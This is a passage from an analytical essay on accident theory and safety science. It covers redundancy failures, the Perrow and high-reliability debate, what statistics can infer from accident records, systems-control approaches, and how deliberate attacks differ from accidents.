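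That assumption has failed several times. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 near Indonesia. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided out of the cloud. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of its separate hydraulic systems. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 because its main and backup guidance computers ran the same software, and both shut down when they encountered a number too large for it to handle.

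The size of the shared part is hard to know in advance. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, found that engineers generally had trouble assessing it. The tenth in the example above is an assumption, and the true figure for a new system may be unknown.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, the second as a backup. But cold stiffened both rings, and the pressure at ignition bent the joint, which could open a gap at both. On 28 January 1986, Challenger launched in unusually cold weather. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven.

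Haavik (2021) points out in *Debates and politics in safety science* that both rings depended on the weather. NASA had reason to know that the backup was weak, because in 1982 it had formally stopped counting the second ring as a dependable seal. Yet many people went on treating it as one. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather. Their managers overruled them, arguing partly that the second ring would seal if the first did not.

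Leveson and colleagues conclude that the backup failed to help and also did harm by making the decision-makers overconfident. If the joint had had only one ring, they might have been worried enough to delay. This is speculation, but it fits how the managers argued that night.

### Other ways backups can do harm

Sagan returned to the subject after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that extra guards could make a plant less secure. He gave three reasons, which apply to machines and organizations as well as guards.

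Extra parts can interact in unexpected ways. A backup usually needs a device to detect the first failure and switch over, and that device can fail too. Downer notes that engineers cannot give every such device its own backup, because each new backup would need another device to manage it. Adding guards also adds people who could secretly be helping an attacker.

People may also be less careful when they rely on one another. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 95% of faults, and a manager adds a second. If both relax and each catches only 80%, together they miss 4%, hardly better than the 5% that one inspector missed alone. If each catches only 75%, they miss 6.25%, which is worse than having one inspector.

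Finally, people may offset the extra safety by taking more risk, like a driver who buys better tyres and then drives faster in the rain. Sagan calls this overcompensation. The managers' confidence in the second O-ring is a plausible example.

These arguments explain why backups can backfire, but not how often they do. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error, his term for common-cause failure. But because the results depend on the simulation's assumptions, they mainly show that his reasoning is consistent. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, fairly objects that Sagan's arguments show only that plants should think carefully about how many guards to use. They do not show that more guards bring no substantial benefit,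 as Sagan acknowledges.

### Where backups work well

Backups work very well against parts that wear out at random. The mathematician John von Neumann made this case in 1956, when computers contained thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. If each of three machines is independently wrong 1% of the time, at least two will be wrong only about one time in 3,400.

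Loose coupling makes backups more valuable because it gives people time to repair the first failure before a second one occurs. Suppose a plant has two pumps but needs only one, and each breaks down at random about once a year. Both pumps will be out of action together about once in 180 years if repairs take a day, but about once in six years if repairs take a month.

Repeated checks on aircraft carriers work because misread dials are mostly random errors and there is usually time to correct them. Downer adds that critics of the reliability calculations seldom object to backups themselves. A 747 with four engines is safer than one with a single engine, even though volcanic ash can stop all four. Perrow and Sagan are right that backups help less when failures share a cause, but in most systems they still provide some benefit.

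### Why near misses teach so little

A near miss can reveal a weakness without the loss an accident would bring, but Sagan found that the American military often failed to learn from its near misses. An officer who reports one may damage a career or embarrass the unit, and investigators can close a case quickly by blaming whoever was on duty. Secrecy makes this worse, because the people who could learn from the event may never hear of it.

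The Thule crash shows how little outsiders could learn. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Defense Department said publicly on 22 January 1968 that the bombs were unarmed and posed no danger of a nuclear explosion. The same day, Denmark, which governed Greenland, said that there were no nuclear weapons there and that its ban on them also covered Greenland's airspace. But the Danish prime minister had secretly acquiesced in American deployments years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Greenland “Green Light”*. The bomber's job of watching the radar was also secret. Independent experts who did not know why the bomber was there could hardly ask whether it might cause a false warning.

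Governments also hide such problems from one another. In *More Will Be Worse*, a later essay on the spread of nuclear weapons, Sagan argues that new nuclear states may not want to discuss safety in detail with the United States, for fear of exposing their weaknesses. Their caution is reasonable, since an enemy could use a list of ways an arsenal might fail.

A false alarm on 9 November 1979 gives some support to Sagan's bleak view of learning. NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system, much as the radar operators had mistaken a test tape for a real attack seventeen years earlier. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. The military then moved such testing to a separate site, which corrected the particular fault, but only after the same basic mistake had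 happened twice.

Other hazardous organizations vary in how well they learn. In *On the Edge*, Alfred Marcus and Mary Nichols followed two nuclear power facilities for several years and concluded that organizations can drift towards disaster unless they keep enough attention, knowledge and resources free to learn from unusual events. This fits the Berkeley group's emphasis on spare capacity, and it suggests that tight budgets contribute to poor learning, as do secrecy and blame.

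### The exchange of 1994

In December 1994, the Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management published a debate about Sagan's book among La Porte, Perrow, Rochlin and Sagan himself.

In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte denied that his group had ever promised perfect safety. He granted that the practices it had described were demanding and hard to keep up, and called the group's work a follow-up to Perrow's.

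Perrow rejected that description. He called Sagan's book extraordinary and wrote that it had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". He particularly liked Sagan's attention to conflicting interests inside organizations. But he conceded that some systems are much better than others at avoiding errors, even when the technology is risky. Aviation, for instance, has a lot of experience to learn from, and powerful people care about its safety because they fly. According to Bourrier, Perrow also credited both schools with giving weight to an alternative to the engineers' view of risk.

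La Porte and Rochlin then wrote a joint reply to Perrow, again saying that the two approaches complemented each other. In "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", Sagan still saw a real disagreement and wanted researchers to ask who inside an organization gains from safety and who gains from hiding mistakes. These questions help explain the cover-ups he found. They also move the theory in a direction that, in Hopkins's view, replaces Perrow's original.

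After these concessions, neither side could simply say that nuclear weapons were safe or that an accident was inevitable. They still disagreed about how much good practices reduce the risk, and neither had a figure for the reduction. Sagan also reaches a fairly balanced verdict in the closing passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, writing that the military had controlled its weapons "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should have expected.

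### Luck or layers

Leveson and colleagues observe that the near misses Sagan describes can be read as evidence either that everyone has been lucky or that the system's defences work well. Which reading is right also matters if someone tries to cause a disaster on purpose, because an attacker can wait for bad luck but still has to get through the defences.

In a later essay, Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, clearly favours the second reading. She credits the absence of accidental explosions mostly to conservative engineering. Designers used simple mechanical parts and followed three principles:

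- **Isolation** keeps stray electricity away from the parts that fire the bomb.
- **Incompatibility** means that only a special signal, which an accident is very unlikely to imitate, can arm it.
- **Inoperability** means that in a fire or crash some essential part fails early and leaves the bomb dead.

She mentions Thule and a 1966 crash at Palomares in Spain as accidents in which no nuclear explosion occurred. These accidents are good evidence for conservative design in general, but weaker evidence for the three principles. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, developed the principles into a complete system only after the Thule crash. The first bomb to use that system entered service in the late 1970s, and earlier bombs had fewer protections.

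A 1961 accident shows which facts can help to choose between the readings. A B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two multi-megaton bombs, both set to "safe". A Sandia report, published in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), found that the crash had set off mechanical steps that normally needed a person. Both bombs had begun the sequence leading to explosion. In the bomb that came closest to exploding, the arming switch stayed at "safe". In the other, the impact turned the switch to "armed" but also damaged its contacts, so it could not work.

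The second bomb makes luck a much more convincing explanation for why there was no explosion, because a crash could evidently move the switch, and nobody had designed the contacts to break at the right moment. The first bomb alone would have suggested that the defence worked, since the switch was there to prevent an explosion and it held. To judge a near miss, investigators need to know how many safeguards were left, whether the one that held was meant for that situation, and how often it fails in tests.

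With a full set of records, investigators could also check whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose that a system has four safeguards, each of which would stop nine out of ten faults on its own. If they fail independently, then out of 10,000 faults, about 1,000 should get past the first safeguard, 100 past the second, 10 past the third and one past all four. If about as many faults reached the last safeguard as the second, the safeguards would be failing together and would offer much less protection than their number suggests. The test works only if people report minor faults as faithfully as frightening ones, which they rarely do.

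We learn much less from counting explosions alone. The Defense Department has listed 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Even if each had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. Several of those bombs did not have their nuclear cores installed and could not have caused a nuclear explosion, so there were fewer than 32 real tests.

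## Testing the two theories and trying to combine them

Disasters are too rare for anyone to settle the dispute by counting them. Another way to test normal accident theory is to measure how complex and tightly coupled various systems are, then check whether those with high scores have more accidents. Perrow's chart doesn't supply these measurements, because he placed the systems on it by judgement.

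### Perrow's chart and the accident record

Perrow acknowledged that this method could be circular. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reprint, he says he may have inferred a system's coupling and interactions from "a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". In his example, an analyst who knows that air traffic control has few accidents may assume that it cannot be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of that. Perrow saw no way round the problem because he had developed the scheme by studying many of the same systems. He suggested testing the scheme on systems he had left out, with stricter definitions.

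A doctor would have the same problem if she rated her patients' diets after learning which of them had had heart attacks. Bad diets may well cause heart attacks, but she could not use her ratings to show it.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that the chart does not match the accident record. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the complex, tightly coupled corner, but airlines have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He put manufacturing in the opposite corner and rated mining fairly low, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents and mining has always been dangerous.

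The point about refineries seems mistaken, because Perrow classed chemical plants separately from the rest of manufacturing and put them in the dangerous corner of his chart. Mining is a better counterexample. But Perrow could reply that the chart predicts only system accidents, and that fatal roof falls in mines are usually component failure accidents. Leveson and colleagues compare the chart with accidents of every kind. To test it properly, someone would have to sort thousands of accidents from each industry into Perrow's two kinds, but researchers cannot agree on how to classify even Three Mile Island.

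The Berkeley side has a similar problem with its label "high reliability". Dulac and colleagues say that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities. Landing a jet on a moving ship is unusually hard, so the crews may still be doing very well for the task, but nobody knows how many accidents an average organization would have had on the same decks.

### Measuring complexity in refineries and office lights

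Few researchers took up Perrow's suggestion. Seventeen years after *Normal Accidents* was published, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that the theory had rarely been tested. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997. Refineries are a good choice because they do similar work with similar hazards, which makes them easier to compare.

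Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, explains how Wolf measured complexity. Wolf treated each refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of how many states the refinery could be in. The number of possible states grows quickly. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million.

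Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. He also found a link between a refinery's resources and its reliability. If there were no real link, chance would produce one that strong only about once in a hundred times.

Wolf's refinery study is probably the best evidence for the core of Perrow's theory, because its complexity index came from the layout of the refineries and not from their accident history. But it falls short of validating the theory. Bigger refineries tend to score higher on an index based on units and pipes, and they also have more places to leak, so size may explain some of the effect. Many of the fires and releases were also presumably component failure accidents. The result about resources fits high-reliability theory about as well as it fits Perrow's. Wolf treats resources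 as a factor in coupling, but the Berkeley group had also said that its organizations depended on plenty of money for training and spare capacity.

Sammarco tried to measure a system's complexity before it was built. He worked on mine safety for an American government institute and was concerned about computer-controlled mining machines that had moved unexpectedly, in some cases injuring or killing people. His experiment instead used a simulated controller for office lights that adjusted the lamps to the daylight and switched to a different setting when the room had been empty for a while.

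Thirty-two volunteers carried out three sets of tasks, each with a simpler and a more complex version of the controller. They rated how predictable and usable each version was, and how easily they could see what it was doing. Sammarco dropped four volunteers because they had given almost everything top marks, while the observers' notes suggested much lower ratings. The rest clearly preferred the simpler version. On a five-point scale, the median score for predictability was about 2.5 with the complex version and at least 4.4 with the simpler one.

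He then compared the ratings with fifteen measures calculated from a diagram of the controller's design, in which arrows show which variables depend on which. One measure counts the independent paths through a diagram. This count equals the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. A chain of four points has three arrows, so it has 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 path. Sammarco's more complex example also has four points, but it has seven arrows, including one that loops back to its own starting point, so it has 7 − 4 + 2 = 5 paths.

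Five of the fifteen measures correlated with the ratings. A version of this path count had the strongest correlation, 0.54, and the others were around 0.3, which is fairly weak. The experiment shows that people notice some kinds of complexity that an engineer can calculate from a design. This is relevant to Perrow's definition, which depends partly on what operators can see and understand. But the volunteers rated only one office controller and had no accidents with it. The measures covered only three of the thirteen features that Sammarco took from Perrow's theory, and none of the three was about tight coupling.

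### Hospitals as a test of the other side

The health researchers Michal Tamuz and Michael Harrison applied both theories to hospitals in 2006. They took five common safety practices and asked what each theory would lead a manager to worry about, but did not measure complexity or count accidents. When two nurses check a dose, for example, a manager using high-reliability theory would worry that a routine check makes people less alert, while one using Perrow's theory would worry that each nurse leaves the responsibility to the other. Another practice, ordering drugs by computer, prevents misread handwriting but tightens the coupling. If someone enters a wrong standard dose in the system, it may reach many patients before anyone notices.

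Tamuz and Harrison concluded that both theories were useful for improving patient safety. This seems fair, but their examples are predictions that hospitals would still have to check. Both theories also lead to much the same warning about double-checking, which is awkward for anyone hoping to test them against each other.

Randall, Slovensky and colleagues came closer to testing high-reliability practices against results in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (2021). They asked 95 children's hospitals how fully they had adopted these practices and compared the answers from 25 of them with an index of serious harm to patients.

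The overall score had no clear link with harm. The odds ratio was 0.91, where 1 would mean no link and lower numbers mean less harm at hospitals with higher scores. The plausible range was 0.78 to 1.05, so a modest benefit is still possible. Higher safety culture scores were linked to less harm, with an odds ratio of 0.63 and a range of 0.42 to 0.95. This result is encouraging for the Berkeley side, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested at least three scores, and with three independent tests there is about a 14% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The hospitals also described their own practices, and those that responded may not be typical.

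Patients are harmed often enough for researchers to compare hospitals, but researchers studying 25 nuclear plants would probably find no serious accidents at any of them, whatever the plants' practices.

### What a clean record proves

La Porte and Consolini reported that American controllers went five years without a midair collision between aircraft under positive control. If such collisions happen at random at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in five years is *e* to the power of −5*r*. When *r* is 0.6, or one collision every twenty months, that chance is about 5%. Five years without a collision therefore let us rule out rates above 0.6 a year with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

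The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of years without a collision. It also works with the number of flights. Controllers handled over 75 million aircraft a year, or about 375 million in five years, so five years without a collision rules out a rate above about one per 125 million aircraft. That figure is more useful to a passenger deciding whether to fly, but at 75 million aircraft a year, that rate would still mean 0.6 collisions a year. Five years without a collision are therefore weak evidence about whether the country will have one soon.

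People usually want to know which of two views an accident record supports. Suppose an optimist thinks a system has one serious accident per 100 years on average, a pessimist thinks it has one per 10 years, and an observer considers the two views equally likely. The chance of twenty years without an accident is *e* to the power of −0.2, or about 82%, if the optimist is right, and *e* to the power of −2, or about 14%, if the pessimist is right. Twenty accident-free years are thus about six times as likely if the optimist is right, so the observer should now consider the optimist's view about 86% likely to be correct.

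Suppose instead that the system had exactly one accident in those twenty years. The chance of this is about 16% if the optimist is right and 27% if the pessimist is right, so the optimist's view is now about 38% likely. One accident therefore moves the observer from being fairly confident in the optimist's view to leaning slightly towards the pessimist's. To get back to 86%, the observer would need to see about 26 more years without an accident.

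The result also depends heavily on what the observer believed at the start.

| Initial belief in the optimist's rate | After twenty clean years | After one accident in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 86% | 38% |
| 90% | 98% | 84% |

Someone who starts at 90% and then sees an accident is still far more optimistic than someone who starts at 10% and sees twenty clean years. They disagree because there is too little evidence to bring their estimates together, not because either has made a mistake.

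When accidents are rarer, the record is almost useless for choosing between the theories. Suppose the rival rates are one accident per 1,000 years and one per 10,000. Twenty years without an accident would raise an undecided observer's confidence in the safer rate from 50% to only about 50.5%, and reaching 86% would take 2,000 such years. A single accident would lower that confidence from 50% to about 9%, but an accident is what everyone is trying to prevent. Judgments about nuclear weapons or reactors therefore depend heavily on starting beliefs. Those beliefs come largely from theories like Perrow's or the Berkeley group's, so each side tends to interpret the record using the theory that the record was supposed to test.

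Pooling data helps, since a hundred plants provide 2,000 plant-years in twenty years. But the plants have to be similar, and the accident rate has to stay roughly steady. If a company has replaced half its staff and cut its training, its clean record from ten years ago is of little use for predicting next year's risk.

*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a clean record never rules out a later accident, but a theory can be testable without being strictly disprovable. If Perrow had predicted that a certain type of plant would have a system accident about every ten years, long clean records would have been strong evidence against his theory. The Berkeley researchers could likewise have predicted how many accidents the practices they described should prevent. Because the two sides rarely gave rates, even good records could do little to show which theory was right.

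### Treating the theories as partners

Some researchers thought it better to combine the theories. Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, examined how complexity and coupling affect the practices meant to make organizations reliable, and how those practices affect complexity and coupling. He concluded that the theories sometimes conflict and sometimes agree about a particular accident or problem, so proponents of each could learn from the other.

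This is more useful than asking which theory is right in general. On a carrier, extra training can create slack, because trained people notice trouble earlier. An additional automatic backup may reduce slack, because people then also have to work out what the backup is doing. Both are standard high-reliability measures, but they could move a system in opposite directions on Perrow's chart. Rijpma seems to have become less hopeful, since he called his 2003 article on the debate "From Deadlock to Dead End".

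Samir Shrivastava and two co-authors proposed in 2009 that the theories seem to disagree only because they look at accidents at different points in time. Roughly, the Berkeley school describes the long period in which people catch small errors before they build up, and Perrow describes what happens once several errors have combined and events are moving too fast. The three researchers added that neither theory could be proved wrong in its existing form, and they wanted to rebuild both as part of a broader account of how organizations interact with their surroundings.

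Perrow rejected the offer in a short commentary. He wrote that complexity and coupling are properties of the system, no matter how long it has been running, and that normal accidents will happen whether or not people follow high-reliability practices. He thought high-reliability theory could not explain these accidents, so there was nothing to reconcile. He also repeated that the misuse of power in organizations explains some accidents.

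He was right that time does not make a reactor simpler, but it can change how much slack people have, as Karl Weick had argued in a 1990 study of the Tenerife disaster. In 1977, two jumbo jets collided on a runway in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. A bomb at another airport had forced many flights to divert to Tenerife, fog had come down, and one crew was close to its legal limit on working hours. On an ordinary day, a late departure there would have been only a nuisance. Weick argued that complexity and coupling can change with the situation, so a system may move across Perrow's chart within hours. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, count his study among the useful products of the debate.

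Haavik and colleagues also mention Scott Snook's study of the 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook described "practical drift", in which each unit gradually adapts the written rules to its own work. The adaptations cause no trouble while the units work separately. When the units suddenly have to work closely together, each expects rules to be followed that the others have stopped using. This account draws on both schools, because the local adjustments are the kind the Berkeley researchers admired, and the accident comes from an interaction that nobody saw.

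### Safety as a problem of control

Accidents sometimes happen when everything works as its designers specified. Leveson and colleagues think both schools are wrong about what causes accidents, because each assumes that something has to fail and so concentrates on failing parts and people and on the backups for them.

Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced brief false signals in its touchdown sensors. The engineers responsible for the legs expected this noise, but the programmers, following their instructions, had written the software to treat such a signal as a landing. The software shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air, and the lander crashed. The investigators had to infer this sequence because the lander sent back no data during the descent, but they thought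 it the most likely explanation.

No part had broken, but the designers had missed an interaction between two parts that were each working as intended. A second sensor on each leg would not have helped, because it would have picked up the same noise. The example also shows that component reliability is a poor measure of safety. Leveson and colleagues note that reactors of Chernobyl's design have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

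They find the same pattern in organizations. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Many of these decisions made sense to the people who made them, but nobody was checking how the decisions would combine.

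Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and work out what must never happen, such as the engines stopping before the lander reaches the ground. They then ask how each command that could cause this might be unsafe. The command might not be given, or it might be given when it is dangerous, come too early or too late, or stop too soon or last too long. On the lander, the dangerous case is a shutdown command that comes too early. The engineers then ask what could make the software register a landing before touchdown, which leads them to the sensors on the legs.

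They apply the same method to people and institutions. A regulator controls a company and the company controls its plant, and each needs accurate feedback about what it controls. Many of the accidents described earlier involved a shortage of arrivals data, warnings or inspections, which would count as a fault in this feedback.

This partly answers Perrow's argument that designers cannot check every combination of failures. If they can start from a dozen losses and work backwards, they do not have to check 166 million sets of three parts. But engineers can trace only the causes they can think of, and they may misunderstand how a very complex system works. For example, the people who designed the lander's legs knew about the noise, but nobody connected it with the shutdown rule.

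Leveson and colleagues hoped that their approach would turn the debate into a "three-way conversation", but it is not a neutral compromise. *Safety III* (2026) describes high-reliability theory as the opposite of the systems engineering approach. Part of the reason, according to Dulac and colleagues, is that most risky organizations cannot wait for the nearly complete knowledge that the organizations in the Berkeley studies had. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers in place for the space shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical components, which allowed it to fly with possible problems not fully resolved. Alert, well-trained crews cannot make up for that much uncertainty in the engineering.

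The systems approach is more practical for plant designers than either older theory, because they can use it to work out what to look for. It is much harder to show whether the approach makes catastrophes rarer, for the statistical reasons given earlier.

### Why airliners are so reliable

None of this explains how airliners, which Perrow considered complex and tightly coupled, became so safe. John Downer, the sociologist who studied how engineers calculate the reliability of backups, has argued in later work that the safety comes mostly from long experience with designs that change very slowly, and less from those calculations.

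Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year. When an aircraft crashes, investigators usually find out why, and manufacturers and airlines correct the fault across the fleet. The lesson stays useful because manufacturers keep the same basic shape, materials and systems for decades. They are reluctant to adopt new ones even when these look better in theory.

Downer uses an accident in Hawaii to show what kind of knowledge this experience provides. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. The aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights. Engineers knew that cracks would form in the metal skin, but they expected a crack to open a small flap that would let the air out safely. They had good reasons to expect this, and tests had supported it, but many tiny cracks joined up instead.

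He calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a gap in what engineers know. Because no theory or test is perfect, such accidents are unavoidable, as Perrow's normal accidents are. But people learn little from a normal accident, because the same freak combination of failures will probably never happen again. An epistemic accident will probably happen again if nobody acts, and engineers can learn something from it about every similar aircraft. After the Aloha accident, the industry changed how it inspected ageing aircraft.

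This account fits the history of flying better than either of the older theories. It explains why Perrow was too pessimistic about aircraft without relying on unusually mindful organizations. It also treats stable technology, which the Berkeley group listed as a helpful condition, as one of the main causes of safety. And it makes it harder to call airlines high-reliability organizations, because under Rochlin's criteria such organizations cannot learn by trial and error. The airline industry learned a great deal that way, through accidents that killed many passengers.

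The Boeing 737 MAX supports Downer's account. It belonged to a family of aircraft that had been flying for fifty years, but Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The case also shows that "stable design" is a vague term. The MAX looked like a small change from earlier models, and regulators and airlines largely treated it as one.

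Downer is much less optimistic about nuclear power. The world has only a few hundred reactors, of many different designs, and society cannot accept a long series of meltdowns as a way to learn. Ruling out a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a meltdown would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or roughly seventy years of running every reactor in the world. By then, many of the reactors would be of new types. Learning from accidents can therefore make a technology as safe as flying only if the accidents are small enough to survive and common enough to study.

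### Why the dispute stalled

Haavik and colleagues write that the debate faded out in a deadlock over who was right. The loose definitions contributed a lot to this, because each side could relabel a system after seeing its safety record. Leveson and colleagues add that the two sides were often talking about different things. Perrow was mostly concerned with design errors in tightly coupled systems, while the Berkeley group was mostly concerned with random slips in loosely coupled ones, so both could be right about backups in the cases they considered.

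Perrow and the Berkeley researchers also had different periods in mind. The Berkeley researchers spent their time with managers and crews, for whom one accident in 1,000 years of running a plant is a success worth copying. Perrow usually wrote from something like the position of a government. At that rate, a government that licenses a hundred plants for forty years should expect about four accidents.

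The two schools were also partly answering different questions. The Berkeley researchers asked whether organizations can lower a risk, and the evidence suggests that they often can. Perrow asked whether organizations can remove it, and he was right that they cannot, at least while the system keeps running.

Politics made agreement even harder. Perrow's theory implies that society should give up some technologies and that their owners have reasons to resist. High-reliability theory is easier for those owners to accept because they can keep the technology and pay for training. Haavik also lists criticisms of the field, without endorsing them. One is that researchers gain from advertising how their school differs from the others, because safety research is closely linked to consulting. Another is that many writers cite Perrow only to show that they know the literature.

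Better data would not remove the political disagreement. Dulac and colleagues borrow the term "trans-scientific" from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who used it for questions that scientists can help answer but cannot settle. One such question is how much risk is acceptable. Two people might agree that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year and still disagree about building it because only one of them would live near it.

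## How a deliberate attack differs from an accident

Accidents usually happen when several things go wrong together by chance. An attacker can cause some of the failures, wait for others and choose when to strike. Neither normal accident theory nor high-reliability theory accounts for this.

### Chance and choice

Suppose a system fails badly only when two particular faults are present together, and each is present a thousandth of the time. If the faults are independent, they coincide a millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001).

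Now suppose that an attacker wants the system to fail. The attacker has a 1% chance of knowing that the combination is dangerous and, with that knowledge, a 50% chance of causing each fault. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. That is 2,500 times the chance that both faults are present at a random moment.

This compares one attempt with one moment, but a system runs through many moments. If the faults come and go from hour to hour, the chance that they coincide at least once in a year's 8,760 hours is about 0.9%. A single attack that year would therefore be less likely to cause a failure than chance would. Attackers add more risk than chance only if they are numerous, persistent or well informed.

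If the attacker can try ten times, the chance of success rises to about 0.94%, but more attempts can never raise it above 1%, because the attacker has only a 1% chance of knowing what to do. The low odds of failures coinciding by chance no longer protect the system, and its safety depends on how hard it is to get knowledge and access.

This changes which safety measures are worth paying for.

| Change to the system | Faults coincide by chance | One attack succeeds |
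|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 0.25% |
| Each fault becomes ten times rarer | 1 in 100 million | 0.25% |
| Failure requires a third, similar fault | 1 in a billion | 0.125% |
| The attacker is ten times less likely to know the combination | 1 in a million | 0.025% |

Better maintenance makes the accident a hundred times rarer but does not make the attack less likely to succeed. Adding a third safeguard makes the accident a thousand times rarer but only halves the attacker's chances, assuming that someone who knows about two of the faults also knows about the third.

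An attacker may not need to cause both faults. Cook writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain hidden faults that are harmless on their own. An attacker who can see when one fault has already occurred need only cause the other, which raises the chance of success to 0.5%. But Cook adds that these faults change constantly, so an attacker's knowledge also goes out of date.

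Accident records are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack. Twenty years without a failure is little evidence of how good a system's defences are if nobody was trying to get past them. Attackers also adapt to defences, so strengthening one part of a system may just lead them to attack another.

### What complexity does for an attacker

Perrow's argument about combinations seems to favour the attacker. In the earlier example of a plant with 1,000 parts, designers checking one set of three parts a minute would need 316 years to check every set. Suppose twenty of those sets are dangerous. The designers have to find all twenty, but an attacker needs only one. Checking at random at the same speed, the attacker would find one in about fifteen years on average.

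Faster searching could reverse this advantage. If a computer checked a thousand sets a second, the designers could go through the whole list in two days, before the plant opened. They would still need an accurate model of the plant and the money to fix what they found. This is one reason it is hard to say whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects on cyber conflict and concludes there is no single answer.

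The security writer Bruce Schneier usually says that attack is easier than defence on the internet. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, he attributes this to the complexity of computer networks and the attacker's freedom to choose the time and method. But he thinks the two sides are more evenly matched in operations between governments.

An attacker, like an operator, has to understand the system. At Three Mile Island, trained operators who worked at the plant every day misread its condition for two hours. An outsider would have known even less. An attacker will also struggle to predict an interaction too obscure for the designers to foresee.

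This matters most to an attacker who needs a particular result. Bellovin argues in *The Economics of Cyberwar* that attacking any well-defended target takes excellent intelligence. He points to Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, whose precision showed how much its makers knew about the target's network. Slayton presents a cost-benefit analysis of the same operation in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* and concludes that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment rather than information networks.

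*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes a trade-off between how fast a cyber operation works, how much effect it has and how well the attacker controls it. Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that attackers need time to learn how a system works, and that a victim who discovers them can cut off their access and repair the flaws they used. In his case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, he found that cyber operations had been of limited use. Healey (2022) replied that this assessment ignores several key factors.

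The trade-off is most convincing for an attacker in a hurry. An attacker with years to prepare can give up speed and may gain more effect and control. The evidence for the trade-off also comes from only one conflict, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

Attackers who do not care exactly what happens can ignore much of this difficulty, so complexity protects better against precise attacks than against reckless ones. Backman (2023), in *Normal cyber accidents*, observes that several of the most serious cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure were collateral damage or involved malicious software that escaped its intended target. In 2017, WannaCry infected about 200,000 computers in more than a hundred countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts, though its makers may not have intended it to spread so far.

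### Vigilance against an opponent

Many of the habits the Berkeley school described work whether or not anyone intends harm. An operator who notices a strange reading can shut down a pump without knowing who or what caused the reading. Cook calls people the adaptable element of complex systems, partly because they prepare ways to retreat and recover. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, operators restored it within six hours by switching to manual control.

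Ebert (2023) goes further in *Learning from safety science*, arguing that research on accidents can help explain cyber incidents in general. This is reasonable when explaining how weaknesses arise. WannaCry spread through a known flaw on computers whose owners had not installed the fix or were using software too old to receive it. A safety researcher would recognize this as ordinary neglected maintenance.

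The comparison is less useful once an attacker starts to react. A storm does not respond to repairs, but Bellovin warns that a well-informed attacker can adapt to recovery efforts and thwart them. A recovery plan that depends on one repair team or one store of spare parts may work after every storm and still fail against such an attacker.

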